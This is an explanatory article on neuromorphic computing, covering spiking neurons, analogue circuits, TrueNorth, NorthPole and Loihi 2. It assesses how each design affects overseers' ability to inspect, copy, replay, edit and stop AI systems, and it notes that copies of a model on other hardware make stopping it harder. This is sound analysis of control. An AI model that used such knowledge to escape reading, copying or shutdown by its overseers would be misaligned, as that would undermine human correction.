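# Neuromorphic computing: how spiking and analogue hardware works, and what it changes for control and interpretability

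## Spikes, analogue circuits and what a digital computer lets an overseer do

Neuromorphic computing is the design of computers modelled on nervous systems. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, keep memory in the same tissue that does the computing, and stay silent most of the time. Neuromorphic chips imitate some of these traits, rarely all, mostly to save energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, 2025), while a single high-end graphics chip draws 300 to 700. The comparison is loose, since a brain and a graphics chip do different work, but it has motivated the field since the 1980s. Most uses so far are small and close to a sensor. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) lists nerve implants, drones, satellite tracking and audio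 processing on less than a milliwatt.

The hardware also matters to anyone overseeing an AI system. Most methods for inspecting and controlling neural networks were developed on ordinary digital computers and rely on three of their properties: stored numbers stay the same, copies are identical to the original, and running a program twice can give nearly the same result. Some neuromorphic chips keep all three properties, while others give up some of them to use less power.

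### Where the energy goes

An ordinary computer stores data in one place and processes it in another. To multiply an input by a weight (the number that sets the strength of one connection in a neural network), the processor fetches both from memory, multiplies them and sends the result back. *A New Era in Computing* (2026), a review of neuromorphic chips, traces the bottlenecks and high power draw of conventional machines to this separation, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. The problem is severe for neural networks because they have many weights and do little computation with each one.

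Moving data takes energy because a wire stores charge. A circuit has to charge a wire to switch it from 0 to 1, and a longer wire needs more charge. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead found that one operation in a digital computer used about a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. He attributed a factor of roughly 100 to wiring, since most of the charge went into the wires rather than the transistors at their ends, and a factor of roughly 10,000 to how digital logic works, since a typical operation switched about 10,000 transistors.

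Three decades later, Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, put the loss from wiring at a factor of more than 1,000 on a single chip, and at least another thousandfold for a signal that leaves the chip. He also estimated the power needed to run a network of about a trillion weights 30 times a second. A good digital design would need about 1.5 watts if every weight were on the same chip as the arithmetic, and 10 to 100 times more if the weights were on separate memory chips.

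Digital designers can recover much of the wiring loss without giving up digital numbers. Google's tensor processing unit, a chip for neural networks, does this by placing its multipliers side by side, so that data move only from one to the next. The factor of 10,000 is harder to recover, and Mead proposed a different kind of circuit to do it.

### Computing with transistor physics

Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who coined the word "neuromorphic", wanted to compute directly with a transistor's current, which varies smoothly over many orders of magnitude. He objected that digital designers reduce this current to a 0 or a 1, and then rebuild multiplication out of thousands of logic gates.

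The physics of analogue components performs several operations with little added circuitry. Over much of a transistor's range, the current through it rises exponentially with the voltage on its control terminal, much as the current through a nerve membrane rises with the voltage across it. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, by Kirchhoff's law. A capacitor sums current over time. A floating gate, a patch of silicon wrapped in insulator, holds whatever amount of charge a circuit puts on it, so it can store a weight of 0.37 as easily as a 0 or a 1.

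In Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, each pixel had a light sensor and resistive links to its six neighbours. The resistor network settled to an average of the nearby light, weighted towards closer pixels. Each pixel then output the difference between its own reading and that average, so the circuit enhanced edges without running a program.

The retina also had a defect common in analogue hardware. Under perfectly even light it should have produced a blank image, but it produced a random pattern because no two of its transistors were the same. Such fixed differences between components designed to be identical are called mismatch. Mead's remedy was adaptation. In a later version of the pixel, ultraviolet light let charge creep onto or off a floating gate until the outputs evened out. He regarded this as the simplest form of learning and expected large analogue systems to depend on it. Adaptation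 complicates oversight, because once a chip has adapted, the design drawings no longer fully describe it, and each copy has its own corrections.

Mead estimated that his analogue chips used about 10,000 times less energy than comparable digital ones, and about 100,000 times more than the brain. He was assessing his own invention, and the estimates depend on treating what the retina did as "equivalent" to a certain number of digital operations. He also expected transistors to approach their physical limits at around a tenth of a micrometre, within ten years. Digital transistors shrank well past that point, so analogue circuits have had to compete with digital ones that kept improving. In 2022 Mead was still favourable but guarded. He thought an analogue chip might run a trained network on 10,000 times less power than a digital one, but said nobody had tried the idea on a truly large network.

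### Four separate choices

The word "neuromorphic" now covers four design choices that an engineer can make independently of one another.

A spike is an all-or-nothing pulse. Any information it carries lies in whether and when it occurs. The units of a spiking neural network hold a state over time and communicate by spikes. Eshraghian and colleagues explain that spikes reduce the arithmetic because multiplying a weight by a spike means multiplying by 1, so the hardware only has to look up the weight.

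Event-driven hardware computes only when a spike or a change in the input arrives, whereas a conventional chip computes on every tick of its clock. In an event camera, for example, each pixel sends a signal only when it detects a change in brightness, so a still scene produces almost no data.

A designer also chooses where computation happens. In-memory computing does the calculations where the weights are stored, or right beside them, and can be digital or analogue.

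The remaining choice is how to represent numbers. Digital hardware uses patterns of 0s and 1s, while analogue hardware uses a physical quantity such as voltage, charge or conductance (how easily a device lets current through).

Real machines combine these features in different ways. A spiking network simulated on a graphics chip has spikes but none of the other features. Gebregiorgis and colleagues note that engineers still train most spiking networks this way, updating every neuron in step because conventional processors are more efficient at that. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, uses event-driven messages for ordinary deep learning. Its chip starts a multiplication only when both numbers have arrived, and it skips zeros. A grid of floating gates that multiplies voltages by stored charges is analogue and computes in memory, but has no spikes. *A New Era in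 Computing* reserves the term "hybrid" for chips whose neurons are analogue circuits but whose spikes travel over a digital network. Researchers also disagree about which chips count as neuromorphic. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, leave IBM's NorthPole chip off their timeline of neuromorphic systems because neurons are not its core units of computation.

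The four choices differ greatly in how they affect oversight. A spike is easy to record exactly, even on a chip with analogue neurons, because only its presence matters, not its shape. Measuring an analogue voltage introduces some error. Hardware without a common clock is also difficult to inspect because there may be no moment at which one can record the state of the whole chip. Gebregiorgis and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a formal theory of computation for fully asynchronous machines.

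### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Nearly all spiking hardware uses some version of one simple neuron. Its origin is an experiment of 1907, in which Louis Lapicque drove current into the nerve of a frog's leg and timed the twitch. He concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a capacitor with a resistor across it. Incoming current charges it up and the charge leaks away. In continuous time,

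$$\tau \frac{dU}{dt} = -U + RI$$

where $U$ is the membrane potential (the neuron's running total), $I$ the incoming current, $R$ the resistance, and $\tau$ the time constant, typically between 1 and 100 milliseconds. Once the potential crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike and resets. Computers work in discrete steps, and Eshraghian and colleagues give this form:

$$U[t] = \beta\,U[t-1] + W X[t] - \theta\,S[t-1]$$

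Here $\beta$ is the fraction of the potential that remains after each step, $W X[t]$ is the weighted input, and $\theta$ is the threshold. $S[t]$ is 1 if $U[t]$ exceeds $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

A neuron with a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1 receives an input of 0.5 at every step. Its potential starts at zero and rises to 0.5 at step one. At step two it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95, just below the threshold. At step three it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.355, and the neuron fires.

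The rule for resetting a neuron after a spike varies. The equation above subtracts the threshold from the potential at the next step, so any surplus carries over. Gebregiorgis and colleagues describe a neuron whose potential drops back to its resting value, usually zero. The table shows ten steps under each rule, then repeats the subtraction rule with the input one per cent larger. Spikes are in bold.

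| Step | Reset to zero, input 0.5 | Subtract threshold, input 0.5 | Subtract threshold, input 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| 3 | **1.355** | **1.355** | **1.369** |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.950 | **1.148** | **1.168** |
| 6 | **1.355** | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.980 | **1.006** |
| 8 | 0.950 | **1.382** | 0.410 |
| 9 | **1.355** | 0.743 | 0.874 |
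| 10 | 0.500 | **1.169** | **1.292** |

With the same weight and the same input, one reset rule gives three spikes in ten steps and the other gives four. Copying a spiking network from one chip to another therefore requires the exact rule its neurons follow as well as its weights.

The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to the spacing of its inputs. Suppose the neuron receives only two inputs, each of 0.6. If they arrive three steps apart, enough of the first remains for the total to reach 1.037, and the neuron fires. If they arrive four steps apart, the total reaches only 0.994, and the neuron does not fire.

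### Counting spikes or timing them

A spike's size carries no information, so a spiking network has to represent a value through the number or timing of its spikes. A rate code uses how many spikes occur over some interval, while a timing code uses exactly when they occur, such as how soon the first one comes.

The example neuron can illustrate both counting spikes and timing them. With the reset to zero, inputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per step produce four, three and one spikes in twelve steps, with the first spike at steps three, four and seven respectively. Counting takes all twelve steps, while timing gives an answer as soon as the first spike appears and so needs only one spike.

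Timing is fragile, though, as the last two columns of the table show. An input one per cent larger moves the third spike from step eight to step seven, while the count over ten steps stays at four. A one per cent error of that kind would be a fault on a digital chip, but mismatch can produce it routinely on an analogue chip, so a timing code needs more precise analogue hardware than a rate code does.

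An inspector can read a rate code by counting spikes, but counts leave out the information that a timing code carries. The inspector may not know in advance which code a network uses. Engineers who convert a conventional trained network into a spiking one typically use rates. According to Gebregiorgis and colleagues, networks trained directly on spikes can learn to use rates, timing or a mixture, depending on what helps with the task.

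### Training a network that jumps

Nearly all modern neural networks learn by backpropagation. A program measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the network, calculating for each weight how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This amount is a product of derivatives, one for each stage between the weight and the output.

Spikes make this product of derivatives useless for training. As the potential rises towards the threshold, the output stays at 0, and at the threshold it jumps to 1 and stays there. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) notes that the derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. One zero in the chain makes the whole product zero, so the calculated effect of a small change to any earlier weight is also zero, and training cannot start.

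The usual way round is to cheat in one direction only. The network runs forward with real spikes. On the way back, the program replaces the missing derivative with a smooth stand-in, the surrogate gradient. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses this one, where $x$ is the distance of the potential from the threshold:

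$$g(x) = \frac{0.3}{1 + (\pi x)^2}$$

In the worked example, the formula gives 0.087 at step one, when the potential was 0.5 below the threshold, 0.293 at step two, when it was 0.05 below, and 0.134 at step three, when it was 0.355 above. The correction is largest at step two, where a slightly higher potential would have made the neuron fire. Some engineers use a different curve, such as the slope of a "fast sigmoid", which also peaks at the threshold and falls off on either side.

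Researchers still disagree about what the substitute is a gradient of. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) repeats a common description, that training descends a smoothed, virtual version of the error. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) disputes this, arguing that surrogate gradients are in general not the gradient of any such surrogate error. It finds stronger theoretical support for the method in networks whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with the potential, because there the surrogate matches the slope of the probability curve. The method still works well in practice. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites a spiking network, QKFormer, that reaches 85.65 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with about 65 million weights.

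To work backwards through time, the program must store every neuron's state at every step, which takes a lot of memory. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) concludes that the method is unsuitable for neuromorphic hardware. That is right for learning that happens entirely on a small chip but too strong in general, because engineers can train the network on a conventional machine and load the finished weights onto the chip. They can also run the forward pass on an analogue chip and compute the corrections outside it. Gebregiorgis and colleagues report that this lets training compensate for mismatch. A spiking network trained on a conventional machine exists as an ordinary digital file before any neuromorphic chip runs it, whereas a network that learns on its own chip may never exist as such a file.

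### Six operations on a GPU

Most neural networks run on a digital chip called the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which is the standard for comparison here. Six operations make up most of what an overseer can do to a system running on a GPU.

- *Reading.* Every weight sits at an address in memory, and so, for a moment, does every activation, the number that a unit puts out for a given input. A programmer can attach a few lines of code to any layer and save its activations as they pass. The volume is manageable. Mead counts 8.3 million units in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020; at two bytes each, a complete record of one pass through them would fill about 17 megabytes.
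- *Copying.* A trained network is a file. QKFormer's 65 million weights, at four bytes each, come to about 260 megabytes, and a checksum can confirm that two copies agree to the last bit.
- *Freezing.* Weights on a GPU do not change unless a program changes them, and in ordinary use after training none does. A checkpoint, a file that saves the weights together with everything else a run needs in order to continue, lets an engineer halt training on Tuesday and resume from the same point on Friday.
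- *Replaying.* With the same weights, the same input and the same starting value for the random-number generator, a run comes out nearly the same a second time.
- *Editing.* An engineer can alter one weight for good, or overwrite one activation in the middle of a run and let the rest proceed. If the output changes, that activation had a part in causing it.
- *Stopping.* An operator ends the program or cuts the power. The file survives, so stopping by mistake costs little, and that makes people readier to do it.

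Exact copying depends on the digital circuit restoring each signal at every step, which Mead singles out as the great advantage of digital technology. A voltage that has sagged a little still counts as a 1, and the next gate puts out a clean 1. Analogue circuits do not restore signals, so noise accumulates from stage to stage. Writing a weight into an analogue memory is also slow, because a machine has to read the value, adjust it and read it again until it is close enough. Afterwards the value may drift, or change slowly in storage.

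An edit is good evidence only if the run would have repeated its original result without the edit. Editing therefore requires the ability to replay a run, which requires an exact copy of its starting state.

GPUs do not always replay a computation exactly either. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the rounding. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and if they add their shares to a common total as they finish, the order can change from run to run. It can also change with the number of other requests the chip is processing at the same time. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a language model scores two words almost equally, because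 a different choice of word changes the text that follows. Software can force a fixed order, which slows the computation somewhat and does not guarantee the same result on another model of chip. In an analogue circuit, the variation comes from heat and from the components themselves, so it cannot be removed by changing a setting.

The six operations are available only to whoever holds the weights and the machine, so a customer who uses a model over the internet can perform none of them. Easy copying also makes a model harder to stop, because shutting down one copy does not affect another on someone else's hardware.

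An engineer can have complete access to a network and still not understand it. It is easy to explain why the example neuron fired at step three, because it has one input and a known equation. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Its owner can read each of them exactly, but training set their values, and nobody decided what any of them should represent. Mead complained in 1990 that the nervous system comes without a manual and that engineers would have to work backwards from the finished system. Engineers face the same problem with a trained network on a GPU, though they have far better instruments for studying it. They can silence one unit, watch the answer change and conclude that the unit mattered, without knowing what it represents.

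## IBM's TrueNorth and NorthPole: fully digital and predictable

IBM has built two large chips modelled in part on the brain, TrueNorth (announced in 2014) and NorthPole (2023). Both are digital throughout, so they keep most of the properties that make a network on a GPU easy to copy, replay and check. TrueNorth computes with spikes, but NorthPole, from the same research group, does not.

### TrueNorth

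DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded TrueNorth under a programme that began in 2008. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (Merolla et al., 2014) describes the chip, which has 5.4 billion transistors and is divided into 4,096 cores. Together the cores hold a million neurons and 256 million synapses, the connections between neurons.

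Each TrueNorth core has 12.75 kilobytes of memory, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). A single circuit computes the core's 256 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in turn, which saves space. The core has 256 input lines, and its memory holds one bit for each pairing of a line with a neuron, recording whether the two are connected. Those bits fill 8 of the 12.75 kilobytes.

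A one-bit connection can only be on or off, so its strength depends on the line's type and the neuron it reaches. Each line has one of four types, and each neuron has four weights, one for each type. Engineers who need finer weights feed the same input into several lines, as *TrueHappiness* (2016) did for a network that recognises emotions. If a neuron's four weights are 1, 2, 4 and −8, switching the four connections on or off gives any whole number from −8 to 7, but one input then occupies four of the core's 256 lines.

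When a neuron fires, its core sends a packet with the address of one input line and a delay of 1 to 15 time steps of one millisecond each. Within each step, the circuits process spikes as they arrive, without a common clock.

The chip used very little power. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* gives 72 milliwatts for one chip. MQL5's *IBM creates 'super' chip for Neural Networks* relays the original paper's measurement of 63 milliwatts, taken while the chip detected and classified objects in small-format video at 30 frames a second. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports 170 to 275 milliwatts for heavier work, classifying 1,200 to 2,600 tiny colour images a second.

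### Matching the chip to a simulator

IBM's engineers designed TrueNorth to correspond one-to-one with a software simulator called Compass (Electronics360, *IBM seeks customers for neural network breakthrough*). Given the same network, starting state and input, the simulator and the chip should produce the same spikes in the same milliseconds.

TrueNorth can do this without a common clock, even though spikes may well reach a core in a different order from one run to the next. Its neurons add whole numbers, which give the same total in any order as long as the total stays within range, unlike the rounded numbers that GPUs usually add. The delay in each packet also fixes the step at which a spike counts, so a packet that takes a slow route across the chip still has its effect at the right time.

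The cores also contain random number generators, which are meant to imitate the irregular firing of real neurons, according to Portside. An exact match is still possible if the generators are the usual digital kind, which repeat the same sequence from the same starting value. An engineer then has to copy the starting values along with the weights.

Engineers can test the match by running the same networks on both and comparing the spikes one by one. Networks with many feedback loops are the most sensitive test, because a single missing spike changes when other neurons fire, and those changes spread until the two records soon look nothing alike. Comparing only the final answers would be a much weaker test, since a spike can move to a different time step without changing the total count.

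If the match holds, an engineer can inspect the simulator instead of the chip, pausing it at any step to read every membrane potential. A fault found in the simulated network is also a fault on the chip, and a mathematical proof about that network also applies to the chip. Testing cannot cover every possible network, so the match is well supported but not proved, and a manufacturing defect could break it on an individual chip.

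TrueNorth also could not learn while it ran, because its synapses had no mechanism for changing. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) lists this as a limitation. For an overseer it is an advantage, since the file the engineers loaded remains a correct description of the network.

### How NorthPole works

One drawback of spikes is that they are slow. A rate code needs up to 15 steps to distinguish the numbers from 0 to 15, which takes 15 milliseconds on TrueNorth. An ordinary digital circuit stores any of those numbers in four bits and can multiply it at once. NorthPole uses ordinary digital numbers instead of spikes. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports IBM's claim that NorthPole is about 4,000 times faster than TrueNorth at recognising images and detecting objects.

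NorthPole has 22 billion transistors and 256 cores. Each core multiplies whole numbers of 8, 4 or 2 bits, and halving the number of bits doubles the operations per clock cycle. The chip has 224 megabytes of memory, of which 192 are spread among the cores and 32 buffer inputs and outputs. All of a network's weights stay in the cores' memory while it runs, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them repeatedly from separate memory chips, as a GPU does.

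Software also fixes the chip's schedule before the run. On most processors, the time an operation takes depends on whether its data are already close by, and the processor may start instructions early based on a prediction of which will come next. NorthPole has no distant memory to wait for, and the order of its operations does not depend on the values it is processing. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024), a set of slides by the leader of IBM's chip design team, lists "stall-free, deterministic control" among its ten design principles. A trained network suits a fixed schedule because it performs the same multiplications whatever picture it receives. The drawback is that the chip gives up the energy savings of event-driven hardware.

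IBM's main published test used ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time* (*Science*, 2023) compares NorthPole with a GPU made by a similar 12-nanometre process. NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule, with 22 times lower latency (the delay before an answer). The Next Platform identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100, by then an old model. NorthPole classified five times as many images per joule as the much newer H100, which is still a large margin for a chip made with older technology. However, Akopyan notes that the comparison figures came from papers, manufacturers and third parties, so IBM did not measure every chip under the same conditions.

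### A language model on 16 cards

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards in a single server, although NorthPole's designers did not have language models in mind. Each of the model's 14 layers had its own card, and the output stage used the remaining two. The cards processed text as a pipeline, serving 28 users at the same time.

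The system produced 28,356 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each user received a new one about every millisecond. The 16 cards together drew 672 watts. Appuswamy and colleagues ran the same model on several GPUs, and the table gives their results for NorthPole and three of the GPU settings. The last column is NorthPole's tokens per joule divided by the GPU's.

| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Watts per card | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's energy advantage |
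|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 42 | 42.2 | |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 700 | 0.58 | 72.7 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 700 | 4.78 | 8.8 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 72 | 19.2 | 2.2 |

NorthPole's main achievement is to be fast and efficient at once, while a GPU has to trade one for the other. IBM's headline figure, a 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency, comes from comparing NorthPole with an H100 serving a single user. That is the H100's fastest setting, but it wastes a lot of energy because the GPU fetches all the weights to produce one token for one person. With 16 users, the advantage falls to 8.8-fold. Against the L4, a small, low-power GPU, it is only 2.2-fold, but NorthPole answers 47 times faster.

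The energy figures for the GPUs are also rough. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure how power varied with the number of users, so they used one power figure for each GPU, which they concede may understate GPU efficiency. If an H100 with a single user drew 350 watts, the headline advantage would halve. The GPU software may also have been slow. At 4 bits each, 3 billion weights take up 1.5 gigabytes, which an H100 can read from memory in about half a millisecond. The measured time was 2.46 milliseconds, so most of it went on something other than reading weights.

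NorthPole also ran at lower precision than the GPUs. It used 4 bits for both weights and activations, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations because Appuswamy and colleagues knew of no GPU software that could run the model with both at 4 bits. They attribute NorthPole's results mainly to its fast on-chip memory and secondarily to its lower precision.

That is plausible for one user, since the weights make up nearly all the data that a GPU has to move, and they were stored at 4 bits in both systems. It is less convincing for 64 users, because a language model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token in a conversation and rereads it for each new token. From the model's published dimensions, 64 half-finished answers need about 5.6 gigabytes of cache at 16 bits, but only 1.4 at 4 bits. With the weights included, a 4-bit cache would reduce what the GPU reads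 per step from 7.1 gigabytes to 2.9, or 2.4 times less. If reading memory is what limits the L4, the difference in precision could therefore account for all of NorthPole's 2.2-fold energy advantage over it, but not for the 47-fold difference in speed.

Lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly in this test. On a set of programming problems, the original 16-bit model scored 0.300 and the 4-bit version on NorthPole scored 0.292. Both scores are low because IBM cut the training short to concentrate on the hardware.

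### What has to fit

NorthPole's speed depends on keeping the whole model in on-chip memory, which is also its main limitation. One layer of the 3-billion-weight model has about 218 million weights, which take up 109 megabytes at 4 bits. The caches of 28 users, with conversations of up to 2,048 tokens, add about 59 megabytes. Together they take up 168 of the 192 megabytes on each card. If the caches were stored at 16 bits, they alone would exceed 192 megabytes.

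Larger models need many more cards. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses 84 cards for a model with 8 billion weights, partly because it keeps the model's activations and cache at 8 bits to preserve accuracy. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in 28 servers. Longer conversations also reduce the number of simultaneous users, which fell from 28 to 14 when DeBole and colleagues doubled the length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The servers add to the power use. The 84-card system drew 10 kilowatts, while the power budget for the cards was 4.2 kilowatts.

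NorthPole cannot train a model. To prepare the 8-billion-weight model, DeBole and colleagues reduced its precision and then retrained it on eight H100 GPUs for up to two weeks. The result matched the original's average score on 19 tests (56.8 against 56.4). Changing the model later requires more work on GPUs and a new file for the cards.

In November 2025, DeBole and colleagues described NorthPole as "currently available as a research prototype", and IBM does not appear to have announced a commercial version since. In June 2026, Dharmendra Modha, who led the work on both chips, linked on his personal website to a report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had flight-tested "IBM's AI processor", without saying which one. In *False Positives and False Negatives* (2026), Modha counts NorthPole among three chips that he and his colleagues created, but does not mention a product.

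### The six operations on NorthPole

Copying a model works as it does on a GPU. IBM's software loads the model onto the cards from ordinary binary files, and the same files can put an identical network on any number of cards. The weights stay fixed because the chip does not train them. To change a weight, an engineer edits the file and reloads it.

Replaying a run should be easier on NorthPole than on a GPU, because NorthPole's schedule fixes the order of additions. DeBole and colleagues saw small variations in the time per token, caused by the host computers and the connections between cards, but these don't change which token is produced. Appuswamy and colleagues had the model always choose the highest-scoring token, so replaying their runs needs no random numbers.

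Activations are harder to read on NorthPole than on a GPU because IBM's software sends inputs to the first card and collects outputs from the last. Intermediate results stay on the chips or pass directly from card to card. To read them, or to overwrite one mid-run, an inspector would have to redirect the traffic between cards or prepare a modified version of the model.

The alternative is to run the low-precision model on a GPU and study it there. This is reliable only if the GPU version rounds every number exactly as NorthPole does, including in the 16-bit units that handle some of its calculations. Compass gave TrueNorth's users that assurance. For language models on NorthPole, IBM has published similar test scores, which are much weaker evidence than a match on every value.

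Stopping is as simple as on a GPU, and the host can rebuild the cache of an interrupted conversation from its text.

### Does a chip without spikes count?

Writers disagree about whether NorthPole is neuromorphic. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* covers it alongside TrueNorth, even though it has no spikes. A PNAS article, which Modha excerpts on his website, calls it a "neuromorphic chip". Akopyan describes four of NorthPole's ten design principles as brain-inspired: low precision, many cores working in parallel, memory close to computation, and the layout of the networks that connect the cores. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* points out that there is no consensus on which properties of the brain a neuromorphic chip should copy, so these four may be enough for NorthPole to count as one.

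The Next Platform calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that TrueNorth inspired NorthPole. NorthPole's cores do plain vector and matrix arithmetic, and the publication considers them closer to the AI chips of Graphcore, SambaNova and Cerebras. The timeline by Kudithipudi and colleagues omits NorthPole. Modha told PNAS that NorthPole is an "AI Accelerator" and that neuroscience was not the main influence on its design.

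The disagreement is over whether placing memory beside computation is enough to make a chip neuromorphic. Of the design choices that set neuromorphic hardware apart, TrueNorth has spikes, event-driven operation and local memory, while NorthPole has only local memory. A definition that included NorthPole would also include many AI chips that nobody calls neuromorphic, so the narrower definition seems more helpful. The choice matters in practice because one proposal for changing AI regulation uses NorthPole as an example of neuromorphic hardware, even though weights on NorthPole are as easy to copy and check as those on a GPU.

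## Intel's Loihi 2 and Hala Point: asynchronous spikes and learning on the chip

Intel designed its Loihi chips to change their synapses while running, which IBM's TrueNorth could not do. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* describes the original Loihi as the first chip of its kind with a programmable learning engine in every core. Intel introduced its successor, Loihi 2, as a research chip in 2021. Both Loihi chips are digital throughout, like IBM's, so their weights do not suffer from mismatch or drift and change only through learning.

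### The path of one spike

Loihi 2 has 128 neural cores, each with room for up to 8,192 neurons (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*). Each core has 32 kilobytes of memory for the state of its neurons and up to 128 kilobytes for their synapses. Routers link the cores in a grid.

A spike arrives at a core as a short message. The core looks up the weight of each connection the message feeds, multiplies it by the value in the message, and adds the product to the receiving neuron's input. It then updates its neurons. Suppose a neuron has a potential of 70, keeps 0.9 of it from one step to the next, and has a threshold of 120. If a spike with a value of 3 reaches it through a weight of 20, its new potential is 0.9 × 70 + 3 × 20 = 123. This exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets, and its core sends out a new message. The message crosses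 the grid horizontally and then vertically (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026, *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*).

Loihi 2's cores run at their own pace, without a common clock, so the chip uses barrier synchronization to keep them on the same time step. Each core signals when it has finished a step, and none starts the next until all have finished. A step can be as short as 200 nanoseconds and lasts longer when the chip has more to compute, whereas a step on TrueNorth lasted a millisecond.

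Timcheck and colleagues, who work at Intel, estimate the length of a step as

$$T = \max\left(N_{DO}T_{DO},\; N_{SO}T_{SO},\; N_{SMR}T_{SMR},\; \frac{N_{LL}}{B},\; T_{BS}\right)$$

The first three terms cover neuron updates, multiplications by a weight, and memory reads. Each is the number of those operations on the busiest core multiplied by the time one operation takes. The fourth is the number of bits on the busiest link divided by the link's bandwidth, and the last is the shortest time a barrier takes. The formula uses only the largest term because the different kinds of work overlap. It gives a lower bound on the time, but its correlation with measured times was at least 0.97.

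One overloaded core or link therefore slows the whole chip, so engineers have to think about where they put each neuron. Timcheck and colleagues found that packing the cores for a plain network layer into a rectangle made the running time grow faster than the layer's size. With other layouts, the time grew in proportion to the size.

### Programmable neurons and spikes that carry numbers

The original Loihi offered only leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. On Loihi 2, an engineer writes a neuron's behaviour as a short program in microcode, the chip's lowest-level instructions, and can give the neuron extra variables or several separate inputs. An exact copy of a network must include these programs.

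A spike on Loihi 2 can also carry an integer, of up to 32 bits according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), which adapts a language model to the chip. These "graded spikes" stretch the definition of a spike, because they convey information through their value as well as their timing. They are faster than a rate code because they convey a number in one time step instead of many. An inspector who records the spikes has to record their values too, but these are whole numbers, so the record is still exact.

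### Hala Point

Intel's largest Loihi 2 machine, Hala Point, went to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in 2024. According to Intel, it holds 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Together, the chips have 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

That number of synapses is possible only with very small weights, or with many connections sharing a weight. One chip has about 134 million bits of synaptic memory, just over one bit for each of its advertised 120 million synapses. Hala Point could store about 18 billion eight-bit weights in total.

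Intel's own figures are a peak of 20 quadrillion operations a second, and more than 15 trillion operations a second per watt, on "conventional deep neural networks". According to its small print, the test network had 14,784 layers and received random noise as input. Engineers had removed nine in ten of the connections, and only a tenth of the neurons were active at a time. The test measures the hardware's speed on a network that performs no task.

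The chips probably skipped many of the operations counted in the headline figure of 20 quadrillion a second. Intel also states that Hala Point can process over 380 trillion synapses a second. Even at two operations per synapse, that is less than a twentieth of the headline figure, which presumably includes multiplications by zero.

### Learning from local signals

Intel reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have run backpropagation on the original Loihi. However, the learning engine in each core suits simpler rules. It uses only information available at the synapse: the weight, two other stored values, and traces, which are running records of activity in the two neurons the synapse connects.

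The classic local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which neuroscientists observed in living nerve cells. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the spike, so the rule strengthens the connection. If the sender fires shortly afterwards, it cannot have helped, and the rule weakens the connection. The size of the change shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows:

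$$|\Delta w| = A\,e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau}$$

With $A$ = 0.1 and $\tau$ = 20 milliseconds, a connection's weight rises by 0.061 if the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, and falls by 0.061 if it fires 10 milliseconds after. When the spikes are 40 milliseconds apart, the change is 0.014. The chip can apply this rule without storing the time of each spike. On the original Loihi, a value called a trace jumps when its neuron fires and then decays exponentially, so its value when the other neuron fires determines the size of the weight change.

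Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that fire in sequence, whether or not the network's answer was right. Three-factor rules add a signal from outside the synapse, such as a reward, which determines whether the weight changes and in which direction. Hajizada and colleagues designed one for Loihi 2:

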